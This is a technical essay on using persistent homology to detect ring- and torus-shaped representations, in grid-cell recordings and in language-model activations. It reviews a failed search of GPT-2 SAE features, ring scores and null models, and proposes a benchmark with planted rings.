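Weekdays and months are easy to test because everyone knows they repeat. A network may also use circular variables that nobody would think to list, and a researcher looking for those has no labels to use when fitting a shape. Persistent homology ought to be most useful for finding these variables, and it has helped neuroscientists find rings and tori in the activity of brain cells. But when Siddharth Setlur used it to search the SAE features of GPT-2, it didn't recover even the weekdays.

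### Rings and tori in brain recordings

Head-direction cells are neurons that each respond most when an animal faces a particular way. As the animal turns through a full circle, the joint activity of many such cells traces a ring. Rybakken, Baas and Dunn published a topological analysis of these cells in 2019, as did Chaudhuri and colleagues. *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues, 2022) reports that a few dozen cells have been enough to show the ring.

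Gardner and colleagues looked for a torus, which takes more data because the points have to cover a surface. They studied grid cells, which are grouped into modules whose cells are active at locations with the same spacing and orientation. In one theory, the connections between a module's cells confine their joint activity to a torus, whatever the animal is doing. The researchers recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats and identified six modules. They computed barcodes from between 65 and 149 cells per module, recorded while the rats searched for food in an open arena.

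Each point in the cloud recorded the firing rates of a module's cells at one moment, so 149 cells gave points with 149 coordinates. The researchers smoothed the rates over about 50 milliseconds, kept the 15,000 moments with the most activity, and scaled every cell's rates to the same variance. They then reduced the points to six principal components and thinned the cloud to 1,200 points, favouring its denser parts. They compared points by how strongly they belonged to each other's neighbourhoods rather than by straight-line distance.

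For the null model, they shifted each cell's recorded activity in time by a random amount, independently of the other cells, and repeated the whole analysis 1,000 times. This preserves each cell's pattern of activity but destroys the coordination between cells. In all six modules, the barcode had the long bars expected of a torus, and these were longer than every corresponding bar from the shuffled data.

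Gardner and colleagues call this criterion a heuristic, because the statistics of barcodes are not well established. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because the shifts break every relation between the cells, including any rhythm they share. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* that neural oscillations play a key role in the appearance of the torus. Bars that outlast the shuffled ones are therefore good evidence of coordination, but they don't show what produces it.

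### What the neuroscientists knew in advance

The researchers already knew a lot before they computed a barcode. They expected a torus from theory. They found the modules by mapping where in the arena each cell was active and clustering cells with similar maps, which required tracking the rats' positions. They excluded cells that also responded strongly to head direction. They chose six components partly because later ones were less related to position. They analysed one module at a time because several together would have needed even more cells, much as a sum of several rings in a language model needs far more points than one ring.

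The result could depend on which cells were analysed. In one module during slow-wave sleep, the barcode of 111 cells showed no torus. The researchers then sorted the module's cells by firing rhythm, and the barcode of the 69 cells that fired in bursts did show one. Grouping SAE features badly could similarly hide a ring in a language model.

The same sorting produced the result closest to a discovery. Another class of cells, whose activity followed a brain rhythm called theta, produced a ring that matched the rat's head direction. The researchers hadn't used head direction to define the class, but they were already recording it, so they had a label ready when the ring appeared.

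They also used persistence to infer a variable that their labels could not provide, the position on the torus at each moment. They computed this position with circular coordinates and tested how well it predicted each cell's activity. To keep the test fair, they took the coordinates from a different session and left out the cell they were predicting. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted activity in the open arena better than the rat's measured location did.

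Grid cell activity forms a torus even though the arena is flat. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* points out that periodic structure can come from a periodic input, such as head direction, or from the network itself, as in grid cells. Language models have examples of both. Weekdays repeat in the world. Llama-3.1-8B also places ordinary numbers on circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, although numbers don't repeat. A researcher who tested only concepts known to be cyclic would miss circles that come from the network.

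Later work depended less on the animal's movements. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports grid-cell tori in head-fixed mice running on a wheel. Running along a line doesn't produce the two-dimensional maps that Gardner and colleagues used to find their grid-cell modules. The study concludes that topology can help identify populations of cells in large recordings, and also reports a ring in boundary vector cells, which respond to nearby walls. Finding these shapes without two-dimensional maps is closer to what interpretability researchers need, though the grid-cell torus was already known by then.

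### Ring scores, from genes to language models

A search through thousands of point clouds needs a single number to rank them. Setlur took one from genetics. *CocycleHunter*, by Maggs, Youssef and colleagues, uses persistent cohomology to test which sets of genes show circular structure across many cells. They validated the tool on simulated data and on real data about cell division, tissue regeneration and ageing cells. Setlur thought the two problems were strikingly similar, since a cell's gene activity is also a list of thousands of numbers.

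The number is a ring score. Suppose the H1 bars of a cloud have lengths p₀ ≥ p₁ ≥ p₂ and so on. The score rises with p₀, the length of the longest bar, and falls when the other bars are long too, because they suggest that the cloud isn't a simple ring. Dividing by a factor N makes the score independent of the cloud's size. For a cloud X in D dimensions, *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology*, Setlur's account of the experiment, gives the factor as

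N = diam(X) · √D / 2

where diam(X) is the largest distance between two points. The seven evenly spaced weekdays have a single bar of length 1.08 and a diameter of 1.95. In 20 dimensions, p₀/N would be about 0.25 for the weekdays and 0.39 for a densely sampled circle. A second version of the score uses the ratio of each bar's end to its start instead of its length.

Setlur's search used an existing SAE for GPT-2 and a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. Like Engels and colleagues, Setlur formed 1,000 clusters of SAE features and rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time. Setlur then kept 20 principal components, because the points seemed too sparse in the full 768 dimensions to form any interesting shape, and computed a barcode instead of looking at plots. Computing a barcode takes much less human effort and might reveal a ring that isn't visible in the first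 few components.

The table shows four of the 1,000 clusters, with p-values in brackets.

| Cluster | Why it stands out | Diameter score | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | highest diameter score | 0.065 (0.005) | 1.23 (0.30) |
| 891 | highest ratio score | 0.007 (0.30) | 1.82 (0.005) |
| 426 | low p-values on both scores | 0.055 (0.005) | 1.43 (0.045) |
| 848 | includes a feature for dates | 0.002 (0.40) | 1.44 (0.045) |

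Cluster 426 scored highly, but its barcode had three larger bars instead of one, and the plots showed several small loops. The tokens that activated its features most strongly had no obvious circular order. Many were a capital "E" at the start of phrases such as "Efficacy and toler" and "E-text prepared by". When Setlur asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a common theme, it suggested truncated beginnings of texts. Most of the other high-scoring clusters were similar, and none of the rebuilt clouds reproduced the circles of weekdays, months or years.

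Setlur also tried a graph-based clustering method. The highest diameter score rose to 0.12, about half the score for seven ideal weekdays, but the plots were no easier to interpret. The ratio score also had a weakness. Three of the five clusters with the highest ratio scores had a ratio of exactly 2.0000 but a diameter score that rounds to zero, so their loops must be tiny compared with the clouds that contain them. These loops may come from a few almost identical points.

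### What the p-values measure

Setlur describes the scores of all the clusters as the null distribution. The published p-values are all multiples of 1/201, which suggests that each score was compared with a sample of 200 others:

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / 201

The lowest possible value is therefore 1/201, or about 0.005.

If the reference scores come from the clusters themselves, the p-value shows only where a cluster ranks among the others. About 5% of clusters will have p-values below 0.05 whether the dictionary contains many rings or none. If half of the clusters were perfect rings, none of those rings would look significant, because many of the reference scores would equal theirs.

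The number of tests weakens the results further. Among 1,000 clusters, about five should reach a p-value of 0.005 by chance. Only three did on the ratio score, since the fourth and fifth highest scores have p-values of 0.01. At least five did on the diameter score, which is also unsurprising.

A better null model would generate clouds that resemble each cluster in everything except the hole. A researcher could adapt the time shifts of Gardner and colleagues by shuffling each feature's strengths among the tokens, independently of the other features, and then rebuilding the cloud. Like the time shifts, this breaks every relation between the features, so even a line or a set of separate clusters might differ from the shuffled version. Random clouds with the same variance in each direction as the original would make a useful second comparison.

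### Which part of the search failed

A search like this can fail if the sampled tokens don't show the variable properly, the clustering scatters its features, or the ring score misses a ring in a good point cloud. Setlur mainly blames the sample and the SAE, noting that a million tokens is not many and that features in different clusters shared many of their strongest tokens. Setlur adds that Engels and colleagues trained SAEs for the purpose.

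The last point doesn't explain much, because their circles in GPT-2 small came from ready-made SAEs too. Setlur used the same number of clusters as they did, so the cluster count isn't an obvious explanation either.

A shortage of weekdays is also an unlikely explanation. One feature in cluster 848 responds to the comma after a weekday in a date, and the ten contexts Setlur lists for it include all seven days. If a weekday occurs once in a thousand tokens, a million tokens contain about a thousand weekdays, which is plenty for a barcode.

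Setlur's method of choosing tokens is a more likely problem. Nearly all the strongest tokens in cluster 426 seem to come from the beginnings of texts. Transformers often have unusually large activations at the first token, and if GPT-2 does too, the same few tokens would rank highly for many unrelated features. Leaving out the first token of every text would be an easy check. As a related remedy, Setlur proposes choosing tokens that activate a feature both often and strongly.

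Even a good weekday cluster might have scored poorly, because the circles that Engels and colleagues found were part of a cone. Suppose activation strengths range from 0.3 to 1 and nobody scales the points to the same length. The cloud then contains rings of every radius in that range. The hole is only as wide as the smallest ring, and the bar ends at about 0.52 instead of 1.73. The cloud's diameter hardly changes, so the score falls by about 70%.

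We can therefore learn little about persistent homology from the missing weekdays, because it was never run on a cloud in which the weekdays formed a ring. But the high scores for clusters like 426 are a real problem for the method. The barcodes for those clouds did contain comparatively long bars, and the scores gave no indication that the loops were probably meaningless. Running the same program on the weekday cluster from Engels and colleagues would have shown whether a true ring scores higher.

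Setlur also mentions two limits that better sampling wouldn't remove. The method misses curved shapes without a hole, and the ring score favours clouds with a single loop. If a cluster contained both weekdays and months, its points would form a torus with two long bars, and each bar would count against the other in the score. Cup-length might help with such clusters. In tests on artificial data, Ivshina and colleagues used it to detect a torus even with an extra circle or sphere attached.

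### Training features to share the shape of the data

In a more recent project, *Learning Coherent Representations*, Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026) change how the features are trained to make them easier to group afterwards. The group includes Erik Hermansen and Benjamin Dunn, who were also on the team behind the grid-cell torus. The group notes that sparsity limits how many inputs activate a feature but not which ones, so a sparse feature can still respond to unrelated inputs. Head-direction cells are easier to interpret because each responds to one continuous range of directions.

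Their method starts with a table M of non-negative numbers, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. Row rᵢ contains the strengths of all the features for input i, and column cⱼ contains the strengths of feature j for all the inputs. The features active for input i have a weighted average

φ(rᵢ) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ cⱼ, where Wᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ² / Σₖ Mᵢₖ²

and their spread around it is

Var(rᵢ) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ ‖cⱼ − φ(rᵢ)‖²

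The spread is small when the features active for an input resemble one another. Training penalises a large spread, both among the features active for each input and among the inputs that activate each feature. A second penalty ensures that each input is described well by at least one feature and that each feature is needed for at least one input. Gaukstad and colleagues call the table ε-coherent if all these quantities are at most ε.

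They prove that the rows and columns of a coherent table have similar barcodes. As long as the averaging doesn't stretch distances, the ends of the bars differ by at most √ε, measured in units of the average distance between points. In these units, a densely sampled circle has a bar from about 0 to 1.36. With ε = 0.18, each end can move by 0.42, so a bar at least 0.5 long must remain. With ε = 1.46, each end can move by 1.21, so the theorem no longer guarantees that any bar remains. They illustrate this with two tables derived from a circle that have these values of ε, and only the table with ε = 0.18 has a matching loop in its rows and columns.

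If the inputs form a ring, coherent features should form one too, with each feature covering an arc. A researcher could then compute a barcode of the features themselves. Because neighbouring features would already resemble one another, this might avoid the regrouping that makes ordinary SAEs difficult to search.

Without using labels, the method recovered the expected shapes from synthetic data and from rotated images of handwritten digits. Gaukstad and colleagues also applied it to the token embeddings of BERT, an early language model from Google. They obtained features for years, kinship terms, place names, units of measurement and several other categories, but almost none when they required only that the strengths be non-negative. The digits are a good test of whether the method preserves a ring, but the researchers knew what to expect. The BERT categories are interpretable but aren't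 circular variables. The penalty also shapes a representation during training, so it can't be used to search a finished model's activations as they stand.

In a large model, the closest result is still the manifold for measurement error that the Ising search found, which isn't a ring.

### A test with planted rings

Researchers could test persistence by adding rings to a model's activations and checking which methods recover them. Gene researchers already have a similar benchmark in the six datasets with known loops that Damrich and colleagues used. The known circles in GPT-2 and Mistral represent only three concepts, too few to estimate how often a method succeeds, so most of the rings would have to be artificial.

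To plant a ring, a researcher could choose one token in a thousand at random and change its activation to

x′ = x + R(u cos θ + v sin θ)

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1, R is the radius, and θ is a random angle for each token. Some rings should use every angle and others only seven or twelve, like weekdays and months. The radius should range from obvious to barely detectable. With a hundred rings planted in the same activations, the average token would carry only a tenth of a ring, so one new SAE could be trained on all of them together.

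The controls should include planted discs, semicircles and rows of clusters with the same total variance as the rings. The discs and semicircles are especially important because Engels and colleagues' scores wouldn't rule them out. The weekdays, months and years should also stay in the data, since natural rings are probably less tidy than artificial ones.

To separate the failures that Setlur's experiment combined, the researchers would run the test three times, giving the methods less help each time.

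| What the methods receive | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| the points of each planted shape | judging the shape |
| the SAE features for each shape, correctly grouped | also rebuilding the shape and choosing tokens |
| the SAE features, ungrouped | also grouping the features |

The third run uses co-activation to group the features and persistence to assess the cloud that each group produces. The fair comparison therefore uses both cosine similarity and co-activation to form groups, then gives every group to a barcode program and to people who look at projections without knowing which shapes are planted. The barcodes should use spectral distances as well as straight-line ones, because spectral distances did best on the gene data.

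The researchers should hold every combination to the same false-discovery rate, the share of reported rings that aren't rings. Each combination ranks all the clouds from most to least ring-like. If the limit is 10%, the researchers go down the ranking and count the true rings until false ones exceed a tenth of the clouds covered so far. This works for people as well as programs because it doesn't require p-values.

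If the three known circles are the only rings among the 1,000 clusters for GPT-2 small, a method that finds all three meets the limit only if it raises at most about one false alarm per 3,000 clusters without a ring. The test would need thousands of controls to measure a rate that low.

The same limit determines how many comparison clouds an unlabelled search needs once there are no planted answers. The standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure accepts the k clusters with the lowest p-values if the k-th lowest is at most 0.1 × k/1,000. With 200 reference scores, no p-value can be lower than 0.005, so the procedure must accept at least 50 clusters or none. To accept a single ring, it needs a p-value of at most 0.0001, which requires about 10,000 comparison clouds. The researchers could avoid most of this work by dropping a cluster as soon as several of its comparison clouds have scored higher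 than the cluster itself.

Researchers would still have to work out what any ring that survives in the unmodified model represents, and they could try circular coordinates for this. RWTH Aachen's *New preprint on Circular Coordinates by Vincent* (2026) describes a method by Vincent Grande that selects the best explanation of a circle from a dictionary of candidates. The user supplies the candidates, so the method can't identify a variable that nobody has thought of.

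The researchers could intervene on a ring without knowing what it represents. They could rotate an activation in the plane of the ring from angle θ to angle θ′ and check whether the model's predictions become more like those it normally makes at tokens near θ′, using rotations in random planes as a control. They should do this on texts they didn't use in the search, because the search selects the clusters that happen to look most circular in the texts it was run on.

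A new ring that passed this test would be the strongest evidence yet that interpretability researchers are missing something by not using persistent homology. If the method recovers most of the planted rings but finds only weekdays, months and years in the unmodified model, the dictionary probably contains few other rings.

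## Which other questions need topology

Most of the curved shapes that researchers have described in language models have no hole, so even a perfect ring detector would miss them. Ages, temperatures and character counts lie along open curves, and places form something like a map. An ideal barcode for any of these has no H1 bars, and its only lasting bar is the infinite H0 bar, which shows that the points form one component.

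### How many known shapes have a hole

Two studies come close to a catalogue of shapes. Tiblias and colleagues looked for the best-fitting shape for five kinds of time expression and for cities. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* lists nine concepts and their shapes in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Study | Loop | No loop |
|---|---|---|
| Tiblias and colleagues | dates, time of day | durations, how often something recurs, historical events, cities |
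| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* | days of the week | age, temperature, formality, sentence length, political bias, years, places, colours |

Only three of the 15 entries have a loop, and the one for time of day is doubtful, since the circle fitted the real labels little better than shuffled ones. Two other entries are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Cities fit a sphere best. A sphere has no loop but encloses a void, so cities might produce an H2 bar. Colours form a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface with the hues arranged around it. The bowl has no loop, but a researcher who kept only the most saturated colours might find one.

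Both teams chose which concepts to include, so three in 15 isn't an estimate of how common loops are. They included days and dates partly because earlier work had found circles for them, which may make loops look too common. But neither list includes the circles on which Llama-3.1-8B represents ordinary numbers, because nobody would expect numbers to form a cycle.

### Why some words form a circle

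Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer an explanation of why some concepts form loops and others don't. Their theory concerns word embeddings, an older kind of language model that gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If Pᵢ is the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which i and j occur close together, the relevant table is

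Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry of M is 0 if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they occur together three times as often as that. Training approximately finds the leading eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector assigns a number to each word, and multiplying it by M scales all of those numbers by the same factor, the eigenvalue. Each leading eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of every word's vector.

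The main assumption is that Mᵢⱼ depends only on the interval between the two words, so June and July should have the same entry as November and December. Karkada and colleagues found that this is approximately true of months and years in Wikipedia, where the entries fall off roughly exponentially as the interval grows.

If the sequence wraps around, as the week does, moving every word one step along changes no interval and so leaves the table the same. The eigenvectors are then waves that rise and fall a whole number of times around the cycle. Each wave has a cosine and a sine version, which differ only by a shift of a quarter of a wave, so they must have the same eigenvalue. The slowest pair has the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and gives weekday k the coordinates

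√(2λ₁/7) · (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

which lie on a circle. The faster waves add smaller bends in other dimensions.

A sequence with two ends, such as the years, has no such pairs. Its slowest-varying pattern rises from the first year to the last. The next pattern is high at both ends and low in the middle, and it has a smaller eigenvalue. Plotting one against the other gives a U-shaped curve whose ends don't meet.

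The theory also lets us work out a barcode. If the vectors have enough dimensions and M has no negative eigenvalues, the squared distance between two words is Mᵢᵢ + Mⱼⱼ − 2Mᵢⱼ. Suppose the entry is 1 for a weekday with itself, and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for days one, two and three steps apart. The distances are then 1, 1.22 and 1.32, so the loop lasts from r = 1 to r = 1.32, a ratio of 1.3, compared with 2.2 for seven points on a flat circle. The slowest pair of waves accounts for 61% of the variance, so a plot of the first two principal components would show a perfect ring, but the faster waves would shorten the bar in the full space. If seven consecutive years had the same entries for the same intervals, there would be no loop at any scale, however much the curve bent, because the pairs joined at each r would be exactly those within a certain number of years of each other, as they would be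 for points on a straight line.

### The months without their co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on embeddings of 25,000 words, built from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia text, and on activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In both, the months formed a circle and the years an open curve, as predicted. The years of the two world wars produced kinks in the embedding curve, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars. The word "May" was out of place among the embeddings because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when they calculated the principal components. This problem didn't arise with Gemma, because the prompt made it clear that "May" was a month.

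The theory does not reliably predict how large the shapes are. It assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the table for Wikipedia has about as many negative as positive ones. Its predictions for the relative sizes of the waves were still about right.

In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order after the researchers removed all direct information about how the months relate from the co-occurrence statistics. They did this by setting Pᵢⱼ to PᵢPⱼ for every pair of months. The paper's abstract instead describes removing every sentence in which two months co-occur.

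They attribute this to the many other words that also depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Together these words give the seasonal waves large eigenvalues, which grow with the number of seasonal words. The edit, by contrast, changes only 144 of the table's 625 million entries. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to reconstruct the circle after the edit, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

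The months form a circle in word embeddings, which don't do calendar arithmetic. A loop in a large model's activations may therefore come from its training text and play no part in a calculation.

### Predicting loops from text

Counting which words occur together takes one pass through a text and needs no language model. A researcher who suspects that a list of words forms a cycle could look up each pair's entry in M before recording any activations. If the months wrap around, for instance, December and January should have about the same entry as any other neighbouring pair. The researcher could also turn the entries into distances and compute a barcode.

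Karkada and colleagues use the statistics to explain known shapes. Looking for new ones would be harder, because the 25,000 words form about 312 million pairs and somebody would have to pick out the dozen or so words that belong to one cycle. SAE features pose much the same grouping problem. Seasonal words might make the search a little easier, because a cycle that affects hundreds of words leaves a stronger trace than one that affects only twelve.

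Some loops wouldn't appear in text statistics. When David and Fomin gave models a week with its days scrambled, the ring followed the order in the prompt, which no ordinary text contains. How a model splits up text also matters. Gemma 2 2B splits years into single digits, and its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were similar because the years share their last digits. Text statistics would therefore be a useful quick first check on named concepts, but they wouldn't replace searching activations.

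### Four questions about shape

Finding loops that nobody has labelled is only one possible use of persistence. The table compares it with simpler methods on four other questions.

| Question | What persistence adds | Best simpler method | Evidence of an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a curve closed or open? | needs no labels and no known order | measure the gap between the last item and the first | argued |
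| Do two variables form a torus, a sphere or a disc? | counts loops and voids | principal components, or a fit to labels | good for grid cells, weak for language models |
| Do two layers or models share a shape? | needs no matched coordinates or inputs | correlate their tables of distances | argued |
| Does the shape change during training? | detects holes that form or fill in | measure how far each point moves | shown only against cruder measures |

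### Is a curve closed or open?

Persistence gives a graded answer to this question. Suppose points lie densely along a circle of radius 1, except for a gap. If the gap spans 60 degrees, the loop appears at r = 1, when an edge first crosses the gap, and fills in at 1.73. With a gap of 90 degrees it appears at 1.41, and with 120 degrees or more it never appears. A curve shaped like the letter C can therefore have an H1 bar, and the start of the bar shows how wide the opening is. If the order of the items is known, David and Fomin's ratio of the gap to the typical distance between neighbours gives the same information more directly.

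The dates of the year would be a good test of whether a barcode can improve on a fit, since Tiblias and colleagues found only a small difference between the scores for a circle and a semicircle. With up to 365 points, a barcode could show whether the year forms a closed loop. The researcher should compute it on points that haven't been projected onto a circle, because training a map to produce a circle favours a closed result. Someone who knows the dates could also just measure the distance between December and January in the same unprojected space. A barcode would be more useful for a curve whose points have no known order, where the alternative is to look at plots.

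### Do two variables form a torus, a sphere or a disc?

Two variables can combine to form several shapes, and Betti numbers distinguish most of them. A flat sheet has no loops or voids, a cylinder has one loop, a sphere has one void, and a torus has two loops and one void.

This matters in one task from Tiblias and colleagues, where each prompt gives a starting date and a duration. They used both as labels and fitted a flat sheet, the only one of their shapes that could handle two labels. In all three models they tested, the fit was far better than with shuffled labels, with a score of 2.17 against 0.47 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. But starting dates wrap around, so the surface could also be a cylinder. Researchers could look for the cylinder's loop with a barcode, or test for it with a second fit, using a new distance that combines the circular distance between dates with the difference between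 durations.

For cities, they compared four shapes, and the sphere fitted best in all three models. The margins were modest: in the Llama model, the sphere scored 2.29 and the next best shape scored 2.12. An H2 bar would be more direct evidence that the surface closes all the way around, but it might be hard to obtain because there are no cities in the oceans. If cities densely covered a sphere of radius 1 except for one empty round patch with a radius of 40 degrees, the patch would close at about r = 1.11 and the void would fill in at 1.63. A few hundred cities would leave wider gaps elsewhere and shorten the bar. Voids also take much longer to compute than loops.

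In the networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on modular addition, the barcodes missed some small holes and mostly confirmed shapes that a formula and principal components had already indicated. The torus in grid cells shows better what persistence can add, because circular coordinates gave the position on the torus at each moment, which nobody could measure directly. The equivalent in a language model would be two unlabelled variables that form a torus. That torus would also have to pass a check such as cup-length.

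### Do two layers or models share a shape?

The activations of two models may have different lengths, and even when the lengths match, coordinate 12 in one does not correspond to coordinate 12 in the other. Barcodes avoid this problem because they use only distances, but simpler methods do too. If both models process the same words, a researcher can correlate their tables of distances, much as David and Fomin correlated observed distances with expected ones. This also checks whether the same words are neighbours in both models, which comparing barcodes does not.

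Several of the studies above compare representations in this general way. Karkada and colleagues compared the tables of inner products for the same months in word embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* compared SAEs using optimal transport, which pairs up two sets of features so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. It concluded without a barcode that the SAEs preserved the same geometry with different features.

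The layers of a single model are even easier to compare, because every input passes through all of them. Gardinazzi and colleagues used this to follow holes from layer to layer. But when they chose layers to prune, they picked nearly the same ones as methods that only measure similarity.

Persistence has a clearer advantage when two systems share no inputs, such as a language model and a recording from a rat's brain, so the rows of their data tables can't be paired. But a match between barcodes would mean little by itself, because a ring of weekdays in one system could match a ring of months in the other. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance, an extension of optimal transport, may be more informative because it searches for the pairing of points that best preserves their distances, though it can be slow to compute. A ring looks the same from every starting point, so neither method could determine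 which point on one ring corresponds to which point on the other.

### Does the shape change during training?

A set of points can change shape while its averages stay almost the same. Suppose the points start out evenly spread around a circle of radius 1, then move to fill a disc of radius 1.41 with the same centre. Their mean and variance stay the same, and the average distance between two points only rises from 1.27 to 1.28. But the H1 bar, which at first lasts from nearly 0 to 1.73, disappears. Malhotra and colleagues compared persistence with the mean, variance and average distance when they fine-tuned language models, so in principle a barcode can detect changes that none of those three measures would.

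In two of their models, Gemma-3-1B and Phi-3-mini, the barcodes kept changing after the three measures had settled, though chance loops could explain this. The researchers could check by rotating and shifting the cloud from each checkpoint to match the previous one as closely as possible, then measuring how far each point still moves. If the barcodes changed more than random movements of that size would explain, persistence would have detected something the simpler measures missed.

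The modular addition networks that Tang and colleagues tracked through grokking provide a cleaner example, because their points have a known meaning. Fourier analysis is a strong alternative to topology there, but it requires knowing that the task is periodic. In the circle and disc example, a histogram of the points' distances from the centre would also detect the change if someone had already isolated the right plane.
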